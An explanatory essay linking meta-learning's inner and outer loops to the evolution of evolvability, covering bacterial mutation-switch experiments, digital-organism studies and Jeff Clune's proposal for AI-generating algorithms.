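# Meta-learning, AI-generating algorithms and the evolution of evolvability

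## Learning to learn, evolvability and nested loops

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses experience of many learning episodes to improve the learning process itself. An ordinary machine-learning system trains on one task and gets better at it, while a meta-learning system trains on many tasks and gets better at learning new ones. Biologists study a related property called evolvability, which is how readily a lineage produces useful new variation. Evolvability differs between lineages and can itself change over evolutionary time, so here, as in meta-learning, a slow process alters a faster one.

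Much of the interest in meta-learning among AI researchers comes from the idea that a machine that could improve how it learns would need less and less help from people. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, argues that self-improvement might be the only capability human researchers have to build, because the system could then discover the rest. This is a strong claim, and whether it holds depends on how many resources the slow process uses and how well its results carry over to new problems.

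### The inner loop and the outer loop

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, written θ. A loss function L measures how badly the network does on some task, and training means changing θ to bring the loss down. The standard method, gradient descent, does this in many small steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign sends the parameters the other way. The number α is the step size, or learning rate. Nothing in the formula fixes it. A person usually picks it, and a bad pick either wastes time or makes the parameters overshoot. People also choose the starting weights, the shape of the network and the rule that turns gradients into steps. (Adam, the optimizer that most new ones have to beat, is one such hand-written rule.)

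Meta-learning hands some of these choices to a second process. The inner loop is the fast process that learns one task, for instance by training one network. The outer loop is slower: it changes how the inner loop learns, and judges each change by how well the inner loop then does. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the division, the inner loop works over the examples of one task and the outer loop over a set of tasks. The quantities that the outer loop adjusts are the meta-parameters, written φ here. Its goal is

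$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\,L_{\mathcal{T}}\big(\theta_K(\phi,\mathcal{T})\big)\Big]$$

For each task 𝒯 drawn from the task distribution p(𝒯), which specifies the possible tasks and how often each occurs, the inner loop runs for K steps with the meta-parameters set to φ. The loss is then measured at the final parameters θ_K. The best φ gives the lowest average final loss over tasks. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, calls this a bilevel optimization problem, meaning that one optimization contains another. The two levels are asymmetric because the inner loop has to work with whatever φ the outer loop supplies.

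The loss that the outer loop uses need not be the one that the inner loop minimises. Some researchers score the inner loop on its training loss, others on data it did not train on, and others again on speed or use of resources, according to Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*

The smallest useful example has a single meta-parameter, the step size. Suppose that every task is a bowl: one parameter θ, a loss of ½cθ², and a number c for how steep the bowl is. The gradient is cθ, so each step multiplies θ by (1 − αc). Half the tasks are shallow bowls with c = 1 and half are steep ones with c = 4. Each run starts at θ = 1 and gets five steps. An outer loop that tries three step sizes finds these final losses:

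| Step size α | Shallow bowl (c = 1) | Steep bowl (c = 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.174 | 0.012 | 0.093 |
| 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 0.00005 | 57.9 | 28.9 |

The outer loop keeps a step size of 0.4. A step size of 0.6 is far better on shallow bowls, but on steep ones each step lands further from the bottom than the last. The choice therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and it can fail outside that mix. On a bowl with c = 6, a step size of 0.4 raises the loss from 3 to about 87 in five steps. Meta-generalization is how well a learned way of learning works on tasks unlike those in meta-training, when the outer loop runs. During meta-testing, the meta-parameters stay fixed and only the inner loop runs.

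Searching over learning rates is a simple form of meta-learning (Frans and Witkowski, 2021, *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*). More ambitious outer loops may search for starting weights from which a network learns quickly, a new loss function, or a trained function that replaces Adam. They may also train a network that adapts to a new task from its input alone, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. These options differ in how much they leave the outer loop to discover. Kirsch notes that methods that learn starting weights mostly reuse features the network already has and seldom produce a new learning algorithm. Kirsch also distinguishes learners that are very quick on tasks close to their training tasks from learners that work broadly, as hand-designed algorithms do. Most work so far has gone into the first kind.

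All of this takes a lot of compute, because a single evaluation in the outer loop requires one or more whole training runs. Researchers usually save compute by keeping the inner runs short, but Frans and Witkowski warn that meta-parameters that look strong over a short run can do worse over a long one.

Kirsch asks why an extra level is worth adding if a person still has to design the top one. Kirsch's partial answer is that the outer loop can be simple and wasteful, provided that the learning algorithm it finds works on many later tasks. Schmidhuber (1987) had given a more radical answer in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposing that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. Schmidhuber also wanted to go beyond the first meta-level, with strategies working on themselves under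 some kind of evolutionary pressure. Schmidhuber admits in the thesis that the computers of the time were too weak to show this happening, but continued to pursue the idea in later work on self-modifying systems.

### Evolvability

Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, define the term as the ability of organisms to produce and maintain heritable variation. Over long periods, they treat it as a disposition, which depends on the variation a lineage could generate rather than the variation it contains now. For example, nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae regardless of neck length, whereas the number varies widely among birds. Something about how mammals develop seems to keep that trait from evolving.

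Definitions of evolvability differ on whether the variation a lineage produces has to be useful. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* contrasts a definition by the biologists Kirschner and Gerhart, which leaves fitness out, with one by Wagner and Altenberg, which concerns the ability to produce adaptive variants. A comparison with learning needs something like the second, because changing a lot is not enough to count as learning. In that sense, evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variation that is useful to it.

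The word "evolvability" goes back at least to 1931, when the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson used it (Crother and Murray, 2019, *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*). The phrase "the evolution of evolvability" comes from Richard Dawkins, who used it as the title of a talk at an early conference on artificial life. The written version dates from 1988. Dawkins had written a program that bred branching figures, called "biomorphs", from nine numerical genes. When he added seven more, including genes for symmetry and for dividing a body into repeated segments, figures like flowers and butterflies became possible almost at once. In a 2015 interview with Edge, *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, Dawkins compared this to the first segmented animal, whose new way of developing opened "floodgates of further evolution".

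Dawkins had to program the segmentation gene in by hand. Selection among biomorphs was the inner loop, and his changes to the program were the outer loop. A later program, Arthromorphs, produced such changes of body plan by mutation inside the computer.

Nature has no programmer, so if evolvability improves by selection, the outer loop has to be selection too. In the proposed correspondence, the inner loop is a lineage adapting to its present conditions through mutation and selection, which it has to do again each time conditions change. In the outer loop, lineages that reliably adapt replace those that do not, which biologists call lineage selection. The meta-parameters are the heritable features that shape new variation, such as mutation rates or the way development turns a change in DNA into a change in the body. The range of environments corresponds to the task distribution.

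Frans and Witkowski make the match precise by measuring both sides by performance after a set number of learning iterations. For a genome, this is the expected fitness of its descendants some generations later. In their example, a genome called Red is fitter than one called Blue but carries a gene that kills half its offspring. Red can still win if only the fittest genome survives each generation, but if several lineages survive, Red's losses add up and Blue's descendants take over.

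They then built a simulated world to test this. Each genome in it has two numbers, X and R. Fitness equals X, and R sets the size of the mutations in X, so R affects the fitness of a genome's descendants but not its own. With 1,000 offspring per generation and many lineages surviving, R climbed steadily and fitness rose faster and faster. When only the fittest genome survived each generation, R showed no trend, and fitness was higher at first but later fell behind. R also showed no trend when every genome was ranked equal. Nobody had programmed the simulation to favour fast learners. The idea appeals to engineers because the population provides the outer loop, so they don't have to build it separately.

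Frans and Witkowski designed that world so that one number would control the size of mutations and larger mutations would be advantageous. Evolvability is harder to explain in nature, where selection favours traits that benefit individuals now rather than their distant descendants. Adaptive explanations therefore generally need some form of group or lineage selection. Pélabon and colleagues report evidence for selection at those levels but want more rigorous tests, since evolvability can also change through genetic drift or as a side effect of selection on other traits. They mention one recent experiment that compared these explanations, in which bacteria had to switch back and forth between making cellulose and not making it.

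Even in simulation, the outcome depends heavily on the environments. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) evolved simulated gene networks in environments that alternated between two target patterns, using 105 different pairs of targets. Some pairs produced networks that a few mutations could switch from one target to the other. With other pairs, the populations evolved to develop differently in each environment without new mutations. Alternating the environments raised the best fitness that populations reached for some pairs and lowered it for others. As with the step sizes in the bowls example, what the outer loop finds is fitted to the tasks it ran on.

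### One-off gains and compounding

Suppose an outer loop finds an optimizer that trains networks twice as fast as Adam. Everyone who uses it halves their training time from then on, which may be very valuable but is a one-off gain. Gains compound when one round of improvement makes the next round faster or reduces the resources it needs, so that the first doubling makes the second easier to find.

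One reason to expect some compounding is that an outer loop is made of inner runs, so faster inner runs can reduce the compute needed for the next search. But searches tend to find the easy improvements first. If each evaluation takes half as much compute as before, but the next doubling of efficiency takes three times as many evaluations to find, the second round uses one and a half times as much compute as the first. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each system.

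In the X-and-R world, a gain in R, the ability to learn, speeds up learning but does not make the next gain in R any larger. As R rises, mutations in X get larger, so fitness improves at an increasing rate. Mutations in R stay the same size however high R climbs.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls the stronger property "recursive gain". It occurs when a system helps build its own successor, and the successor then needs less work for an improvement of similar size or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement, as the paper defines it, requires such gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems. The paper also explains that progress can accelerate even while each step takes more work, if enough people and machines work in parallel or share results to outweigh the extra effort. It cites Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research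 productivity falling in many industries. Faster and faster releases are therefore weak evidence of compounding unless somebody has also measured the inputs.

Economists also distinguish compounding from growth that speeds up by itself. Let A be the level of technology and let the rate of new discovery be proportional to A^ε, with labour and other outside inputs held fixed. If ε is 0.5, doubling A raises the rate of discovery by about 41%, but discovery relative to A falls by about 29%, so the next doubling takes longer than the last. Growth speeds up by itself only if ε is greater than 1, a condition that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls self-sustaining acceleration. Past estimates for software and AI algorithms do not meet this condition unless further feedback loops are included. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a possible route to an "explosive" transition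 to superintelligence, in which AI helps with its own research and development and so produces better AI that helps still more.

### Three questions for any nested loop

*Does the improved learner beat a hand-designed one on new tasks?* The tasks have to be new because, as Rezk and colleagues observe, meta-training has already found good solutions to the old ones. The hand-designed learner also has to be a good one. In the bowl example, an engineer who knew the two steepnesses could have calculated 0.4 as 2/(1 + 4) and matched the result of the search.

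*Does the learned method save more computation than the search used?* Rezk and colleagues call the usual defence an amortization argument, in which the search uses a lot of computation once and the learned method then saves a little on every later task. In the bowl example, the search took 30 steps, from three step sizes, two tasks and five steps each. Somebody who would otherwise have used a step size of 0.1 now saves 20 steps on a shallow bowl and none on a steep one, or 10 on average, so the search breaks even after about three new tasks. In general, a search that uses C units of computation and saves s units per task breaks even after C/s tasks. If s is zero or negative on new tasks, the search never breaks even, so the answer depends on meta-generalization.

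*Does one round make the next one faster?* However large the gain from a single search, answering this requires comparing the work done in at least two rounds that produce improvements of similar size. The bowl search fails this test because knowing that 0.4 is a good step size does not make it any quicker to search for the next one.

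## Bacteria that evolved a better way to mutate

The cellulose experiment that Pélabon and colleagues mention is the clearest biological case so far of a slow process improving a fast one. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey made lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* compete for three years over how reliably they could evolve. A lineage stayed in the experiment only if it kept producing, by mutation, whichever of two forms the next round required. One lineage evolved a short stretch of DNA that mutates about 10,000 times as often as the original version, and mutations there can switch the bacterium from one form to the other.

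### Two forms and a deadline

The first form, the producers, makes large amounts of cellulose, which holds the cells together in a mat on the surface of the liquid. The second form, the non-producers, makes no cellulose and lives off the mat. Once a mat exists, non-producing mutants can exploit it. Non-producers use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours mutants that can settle at the surface. In an unshaken tube, ordinary natural selection therefore pushes the population from one form towards the other.

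Barnett and colleagues added a deadline for each switch. They grew producers in a small glass tube for six days, then spread a diluted sample on an agar plate and looked for colonies of non-producers. One such colony founded the next tube, which had three days to yield producers again. The first switch got longer because the mat has to form before non-producers can benefit from it. Starting each tube from a single colony removed the variation that had built up, so nearly every switch needed a new mutation.

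The experiment had four metapopulations, A to D, each with eight lineages. A lineage went extinct if its plate held no colony of the required form, and the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. Without these replacements, all four metapopulations would have died out early. Within each tube, the fastest-growing cells outcompeted the others, while the deadlines imposed lineage selection among the tubes.

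Metapopulation D died out anyway, at transition 48. In each of the other three, the descendants of a single lineage took over. Metapopulation B went through 80 transitions, and Barnett and colleagues sequenced 482 clones from it to identify the mutation behind each switch. They counted 548 mutational events in 84 genes. Many of the early routes were dead ends. For example, a mutation that disables the machinery for making cellulose creates a non-producer, but its descendants then have great trouble becoming producers again.

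Over time, the switches increasingly came from mutations in one regulatory gene, pflu0185, which eventually accounted for 306 of 520 switches. In 186 of those, the mutation added or removed copies of the same seven-letter DNA sequence, GGTGCCC. In lineages that switched this way, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

### How seven letters work as a switch

The gene pflu0185 encodes an enzyme that breaks down a signalling molecule, cyclic-di-GMP. When this molecule builds up, the cell makes cellulose. A cell is therefore a producer if the enzyme is broken and a non-producer if it works.

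Near the start of the original gene is the sequence GGTGCCCGGTG, in which the letters GGTG occur twice with CCC between them. Barnett and colleagues propose that the first duplication happens like this:

1. The cell copies the whole stretch, so the new strand ends in the second GGTG.
2. The new strand briefly comes loose from the old one and reattaches one step back, with its second GGTG paired to the place where the first belongs. The fit is good because the letters are the same.
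3. Copying resumes from there and goes over CCCGGTG again. The new strand now reads GGTGCCCGGTGCCCGGTG, with the seven-letter unit in it twice.

Cells translate a gene three letters at a time. The extra unit is seven letters long, which is not a multiple of three, so it shifts the grouping of every letter after it and the cell can no longer make a working enzyme. A slip in the other direction removes the unit and repairs the gene. Adding two more units also repairs it, because the total of 21 extra letters is a multiple of three.

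| Extra copies of GGTGCCC | Extra letters | Reading frame | Form of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | intact | non-producer |
| 1 | 7 | shifted | producer |
| 2 | 14 | shifted | producer |
| 3 | 21 | intact | non-producer |

Many other mutations break the same gene and turn a cell into a producer just as well, but many of them are hard to undo, and lineages with an irreparable break went extinct. The duplication is easy to undo because the strands can mispair in more places along a repeated sequence. Cells that inherited the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next transition as cells that inherited any other mutation, and 96% of them switched back by gaining or losing copies of the repeat.

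Barnett and colleagues measured the slipping directly by attaching an antibiotic-resistance gene to pflu0185 in the wrong reading frame, so that only cells with a frame-shifting mutation could grow on the antibiotic. The common ancestor of the final lineages already slipped three times as often as the original strain, although it had no extra copy. One extra copy raised the rate another 150-fold, and five extra copies raised it to more than 10,000 times the original strain's rate.

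The threefold rise came from earlier mutations in pflu0185. The gene had by then collected 24, each of which had caused one switch between forms. Some weakened the enzyme, which made the cell a producer. A later mutation compensated by increasing the gene's transcription, so the cell made enough of the weakened enzyme to become a non-producer again. Several rounds of this raised transcription to 30 times its original level. Heavily transcribed DNA mutates more, and Barnett and colleagues found that slipping rose along with transcription. The repeat mutation had also appeared much earlier in another branch of metapopulation B, again after a mutation that increased transcription, but that branch later died out.

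Unlike the number R in Frans and Witkowski's simulation, the repeat can speed up its own growth, because a longer repeat slips more often. This compounding occurred on a very small scale. After the first duplication, lineages restored the gene by dropping a copy 86 times and by adding copies only three times, but among lineages whose repeat had already expanded, there were three further expansions and five contractions.

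Every lineage in metapopulation B that lengthened its repeat later returned to a single copy. Barnett and colleagues suspected that the deadlines were too easy, since a large population with several days to switch will find the right mutant without an extreme mutation rate. They founded 32 lineages from one genotype with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by dropping the extra copy, and all of those failed at the next. The surviving lineages descended from those that had instead gone up to three extra copies. After ten transitions, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. Selection seems to have lengthened the repeat about as far as the deadline required, because a lineage that already switches in time gains little from switching faster.

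### Mutating everywhere or in one place

Metapopulations A and C evolved a cruder solution. In each, the winning lineage had lost a gene for repairing DNA (*mutS* in A and *uvrD* in C), and its mutation rate rose across the whole genome, 300-fold in A and 350-fold in C. In metapopulation B, the genome-wide rate did not change.

A general rise of this kind evolves easily, since breaking one repair gene is enough. It has also happened in other experiments. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* describes twelve laboratory populations of *Escherichia coli* that have evolved separately for more than 73,000 generations. Some have acquired repair defects that vastly increase their mutation rates. But these defects, called mutators, also damage genes that were working well. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead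 of indirect, second-order selection*, explains that a mutator usually spreads by causing a beneficial mutation and then being inherited along with it. This works best in a new environment, where there is much to improve. Once the population has adapted, most or all new mutations are harmful, and selection starts to remove the mutator.

A local rise in mutation rate avoids most of that damage. Disease-causing bacteria have many mutation-prone sequences, called contingency loci, in genes that affect how the cell interacts with its surroundings. These sequences are often short repeats. Because of them, the bacteria keep producing descendants in a variety of states, some of which may escape the host's immune response. The switch in metapopulation B works in the same way, and Barnett and colleagues watched it form from a gene that had no such repeat.

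They also found an unexpected benefit of using the repeat, which was that additional mutations were more common. During the six-day switch from producer to non-producer, 19 of 91 transitions that used the repeat came with an additional mutation, compared with 10 of 167 that used some other route. They attribute this to early switching, which leaves a lineage time to adapt in other ways. Some of the extra mutations were useful. Two, in genes that regulate swimming, together raised the fitness of producers by about 40%.

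The repeat cannot help with a third form that the lineage has never needed. Barnett and colleagues varied how fast the two forms had to alternate but kept the forms the same, so they did not test the switch on a new task in any strong sense. They suggest that a genome with many contingency loci could cope better with novelty, because the switches combine. Ten independent two-way switches would allow 1,024 combinations.

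Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) did compare old and new environments, in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*. They studied digital organisms in Avida, a virtual world where small computer programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for space and processing time. Each program had 100 instructions. One environment rewarded programs for some logical tasks and penalised them for others, and a second did the reverse. The environments alternated about every 3, 30 or 300 generations, for about 30,000 generations in total.

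Kumawat and colleagues then took the most common program from each population and made every possible version of it with one or two mutations, more than three million in all. They counted the versions that were perfectly adapted to the opposite environment. The median count was about 45,800 when the environment switched every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it switched every 300, and one when the population had stayed in the first environment throughout. When the environment changed every 30 generations but at random among 64 possibilities, the count was only 16. Populations had moved to parts of the space of programs where one or two mutations could adapt them to the other environment, but only when the environment alternated between the same two states.

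In further runs, the programs inherited their mutation rate, which could also change. Switching the environment every 30 generations now produced both kinds of evolvability. The programs had many useful mutants nearby, and their mutation rate was about 125 times as high as in a constant environment. Kumawat and colleagues then moved the evolved programs to a world with 127 unfamiliar tasks. Having useful mutants nearby made no difference there. Programs from populations whose mutation rates had evolved under regular switching acquired about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. When Kumawat and colleagues gave the evolved mutation rates to programs that had evolved under a fixed rate, the same differences between environments appeared.

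The local kind of gain is a memory of particular environments and helps little outside them, much like a learned optimizer that works only on its training tasks. The general kind carries over to new environments but also produces harmful mutations in all of them. Kumawat and colleagues caution that their organisms reproduce asexually and cannot sense their surroundings, and that the strong conflict between the two environments ruled out generalists that might have done well in both.

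### Selected for, or a by-product?

Since natural selection favours what helps individuals now, biologists dispute whether evolvability ever increases because it is useful. Wagner calls selection on a mutation's future effects "second-order" and explains that it works only under restrictive conditions. For example, some mutations make an organism more robust, so that other mutations do it less harm. Such a mutation can spread through its indirect benefits alone only if the population size multiplied by the rate of neutral mutations per genome exceeds one. Some viruses and microbes meet this condition, but many larger organisms don't.

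Pélabon and colleagues report the biologist Michael Lynch's argument that chance and mutation may dominate the evolution of genetic architecture in multicellular organisms, whose long-term effective populations are often below 10,000, too small for weak selection to have much influence. Evolvability can also change as a side effect of selection on a trait's average value. Such selection can alter how much variation the trait has, because the effect of a mutation often depends on the genes already present. Pélabon and colleagues think no study has yet convincingly demonstrated direct selection on evolvability itself.

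*Evolvability is a Selectable Trait* argues that evolvability is observable, so selection can act on it like any other property. The paper rejects the idea that this would require knowledge of the future. If environments keep changing, the lineages that adapted well to past changes are the ones still present.

*Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (Woods, Barrick and colleagues, 2011) provides evidence from a population in which nobody imposed selection among lineages. The researchers revived a frozen sample from generation 500 of the long-term *E. coli* experiment. It contained bacteria whose descendants later took over the population and others whose descendants died out. At that point, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers and would have gone extinct in about 350 generations if the gap had stayed constant.

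To test whether the winners had been lucky, Woods and colleagues reran evolution ten times from each of two winning and two losing clones, for 883 generations. After the first round of beneficial mutations, the winners were still about 4.5% behind the losers in fitness. By the end they were about 2.1% ahead on average, though not in every pairing. Four sequenced winners had 16 new mutations and four losers had 15, so the winners were not mutating faster. The two groups differed in which mutations would still benefit them. Six of the 20 evolved winners had acquired a mutation in the gene *spoT*, and none of the 20 losers had. The losers carried an earlier mutation in the gene *topA*, different from the winners' *topA* mutation, that cancelled most or all of the benefit of changing *spoT*.

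Wagner overstates this result by citing it as experimental proof that evolvability can increase as an adaptation in its own right, without help from direct selection. The winners' *topA* mutation raises fitness by about 13% when put into the ancestral strain, so direct selection favoured it from the start, although it was less beneficial than what the losers had. It also did not open a new path for adaptation, since the *spoT* mutation is about equally useful with or without it. Selection did eventually favour the more evolvable lineage, but that lineage had kept a capacity to adapt that the losers lost, rather than gained a new one.

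Wagner proposes a middle position, in which evolvability rises mainly through mutations that are also immediately useful. The main example is an experiment on a yellow fluorescent protein that Wagner's group published in 2020. For four generations, the group let only the brightest 20% of yellow cells survive in some populations, and selected weakly or not at all in others. They then selected all the populations for green. The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow turned green faster and glowed more brightly, because mutations that helped the protein fold also made it more tolerant of further mutations. The group estimated that this tolerance accounted for more than 75% of each mutation's benefit for adaptation.

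The bacterial switch fits the middle position quite well. Each mutation that raised the transcription of pflu0185 spread because it gave cells the form they needed at that moment, and the greater tendency to slip was a side effect. The first duplication was also immediately useful, since it made a producer. The usual objection, that a mutation for evolvability has to survive without an immediate benefit, therefore does not apply. But a by-product account does not explain why lineages with the repeat outlasted the others. Any mutation that broke the gene would have made a producer, and the lineages with the repeat lasted because of what they could do at the next switch.

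One lineage could have taken over metapopulation B by luck, since there were only eight lineages and replacements were drawn at random. The switch also became dominant in only one of the four metapopulations. Better evidence for selection comes from the fivefold difference in survival and from the 24-hour experiment, in which lineages with more copies were clearly more likely to survive. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* takes the result as proof that evolvability is not just a by-product. The result does prove that selection among lineages can build and refine a mechanism for evolving, but it doesn't show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

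Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived". Under their rules, a lineage that missed a deadline died and a successful one replaced it, and they think conditions this strict are probably limited in nature. The environment was also unusually favourable, because the same two demands kept returning and one gene could meet both, a combination that is hard to arrange. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* recounts an earlier attempt to evolve such a switch, which failed because it lacked opposing pressures that kept acting on a single gene. Bacteria under an antibiotic, for example, become resistant through a change in one gene, but when selection then favours sensitivity, the next change usually happens in a different gene. In the Max Planck Society's announcement of the 2025 result, *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), Rainey speaks of evolution gaining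 "what appears to be 'foresight'", but this apparent foresight depends on the future resembling the past.

The most likely natural setting is infection. A pathogen often passes through a bottleneck of very few cells when it moves between or within hosts, and each time it has to regenerate its variety while facing similar attacks from the immune system. Barnett and colleagues take the many contingency loci in the genomes of such bacteria as a sign that lineage selection has acted on them without an experimenter enforcing it.

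## Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms

Evolution has produced better ways to mutate, and it has also produced brains, which learn within a lifetime. In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed repeating the second achievement in software. His AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start from something simple and itself learn how to produce general AI, meaning roughly AI at least as smart as humans. He argues that this could be the fastest way to produce general AI, and that the field was neglecting it in favour of building AI by hand.

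### The manual path

Clune calls the usual approach to building AI the manual path. Researchers first discover the building blocks that intelligence might require, and then have to combine them into one machine. Most machine-learning papers introduce a new block or improve an old one. Clune lists 58 candidates, from attention mechanisms to theory of mind, and says the list is far from complete.

Clune thought combining the blocks would be especially hard. Choosing which of 58 blocks to include gives 2⁵⁸ possible machines, or about 290 quadrillion. Testing the blocks separately doesn't help much, because a version that works well with some blocks may work badly with others. Many of the blocks are themselves networks that nobody fully understands, so it would be hard to tell which one was causing a fault. The most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined roughly six to thirteen blocks, and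 even then researchers could not establish what each block contributed. Academia also rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, whereas combining the blocks might take a project like the Apollo programme.

The argument depends on the assumption that intelligence needs many building blocks. Clune grants that a few might be enough, much as physicists have sometimes replaced many pieces of theory with one. But he adds that a machine that learned everything from a few basic principles would look more like an AI-GA than a product of the manual path. This makes the two paths hard to compare, because supporters of either path could claim a success that used few parts.

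### Three pillars

An AI-GA would learn the building blocks instead. Clune divides the work into three "pillars". The first is meta-learning architectures, in which an outer loop searches over ways of wiring a network. By 2019, such searches had produced networks that beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet, a highly competitive image-recognition benchmark.

The second pillar is meta-learning the learning algorithms. This includes both the search for good starting weights and in-context learning by recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next in their internal activity. Clune likes the resemblance to evolution, which shaped brains that learn. His group had trained networks in which some neurons switch learning on or off elsewhere in the network, so that new skills do not overwrite old ones.

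The third pillar is generating effective learning environments. Meta-learning researchers no longer have to design the learning algorithm, but they still have to design the tasks, and Clune wanted to automate that as well. The search for architectures and learning algorithms adjusts the meta-parameters φ, while generating environments changes the task distribution p(𝒯). The usual objective of minimizing average loss cannot guide both searches, because an outer loop that could also choose the tasks would choose trivial ones. The generator therefore needs a different objective.

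One possibility is to pick a target ability and generate tasks that improve it. Clune expects this to work only if the learner is already fairly close to the target. Selecting bacteria by IQ score would achieve nothing, because they would all score zero. A score can also reward changes that lead to a dead end. He therefore prefers an open-ended search that keeps producing new environments together with agents that can solve them, in the hope that one of those agents will eventually be a general AI. His group had begun this work with obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot.

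Clune suggested rewarding the generator for an environment if agents trained in other environments master it faster than agents starting from scratch, and if the trained agents still have something to learn there. The first condition keeps the environments related, and the second excludes those that are too easy or too hard. He did not expect this idea to work without much more research, and he considered the third pillar the hardest.

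People would still have to design parts of an AI-GA, such as the kinds of artificial neuron it uses. Clune hypothesizes that there would be fewer such parts and that they would be easier to combine. He also objects to the label "evolutionary", since the outer loop could just as well use gradients.

### From hand-designed to learned

Clune's first premise is a pattern in the history of machine learning. People begin by designing a whole system by hand, then let part of it learn, and finally let all of it learn once they have enough data and compute. His clearest example is computer vision. Early researchers tried to program vision directly, with poor results. Later researchers designed detectors for edges and textures, and trained an algorithm to use their output. From about 2012, networks that learned the detectors too were more accurate and easier to apply to new tasks. Speech recognition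 and translation followed a similar course. Clune expects that the methods by which systems learn will eventually be learned as well.

The history of vision only partly supports that last step. After 2012, people stopped designing the detectors, but they still designed the architecture, chose the optimizer and labelled the images. Learning the detectors took one training run, whereas an outer loop needs many, so enough compute to learn the machinery of learning may arrive much later than it did for vision. Clune's best evidence in 2019 was architecture search, but people designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models.

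Even if the trend continues, either path could reach general AI first. Clune expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term, just as hand-designed detectors were the better choice in computer vision before 2012.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune's second premise is that an algorithm of this kind has already worked. Darwinian evolution is simple and has no goal, yet on Earth it led from the first replicators to the human mind. He concludes that learning as much as possible is "the only approach that we are certain can work".

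Clune concedes that natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and nobody knows how to estimate the amount well. In a talk at MIT, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, Clune (2023) recalled being asked at a 2019 debate how he would manage without a planet-sized computer. Part of his answer is that researchers would work out what made evolution succeed and leave out the rest. An AI-GA has to produce intelligence but not, for example, birds of paradise. In 2019 he predicted that this kind of abstraction would cut the computation by orders of magnitude.

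But the more of Earth's evolution an AI-GA leaves out, the less Earth's example shows that it would work. A faithful copy of life on Earth would have the full support of that example but would take too much computation, while a simpler version might leave out something essential. Clune reports that researchers had spent decades evolving agents in virtual worlds without getting anything like the growth in complexity that occurred on Earth. He blames the fixed environments in those worlds, which is one reason he wants an algorithm to generate the environments.

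We can also learn very little from the proof about how likely evolution is to produce intelligence, because anyone who can ask the question must live somewhere that it did. We would see the same successful history whether intelligence arises on one in ten planets with life or on one in a trillion. If one run of an Earth-like process uses C units of computation and produces intelligence with probability p, it takes 1/p independent runs on average to get a success, so the expected total computation is C/p. If p is small, even a perfect estimate of C from Earth's history would be far below that total.

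Some evidence avoids this selection effect. Crows and octopuses became good at solving problems in lineages separate from ours, and our existence did not require them to. This suggests that some of the later steps towards intelligence are not extremely rare. It isn't evidence about the steps before the lineages split, such as the origin of life, because all three lineages share them. Clune writes that we could learn from AI-GAs how likely intelligence is to emerge, so he can't also assume that it is likely.

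Clune thought an AI-GA more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but with "high uncertainty". He supported this view with Richard Sutton's argument that simple methods able to use massive compute tend to win in the long run. However, the manual path needs less compute, and the amount an AI-GA needs was not yet available. He based his case for more funding on the weaker claim that even a 1–5% chance of getting there first would justify a corresponding share of the field's resources.

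### Human data and language models in the loop

The strongest AI systems since then have come from large models trained on text, images and video that people made. This approach fits neither of Clune's paths neatly. As on the manual path, people designed the architecture and the training method, but they needed far fewer separate parts than Clune's list suggests, and the models learned most of their skills from data. Unlike an AI-GA, which was supposed to generate its own training tasks, these models depended on material people had already made.

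Clune does not seem to have expected this route to go so far. In 2019, while discussing the danger of a sudden jump, he listed generating text, recognising images and playing Go among the kinds of training that would never suddenly produce something sentient. Sentience is different from intelligence, but by 2023 he was saying that GPT had almost reached human-level intelligence by training on human data. The 2019 paper did suggest giving an environment generator access to the Internet, so that it could set tasks based on textbooks and online videos.

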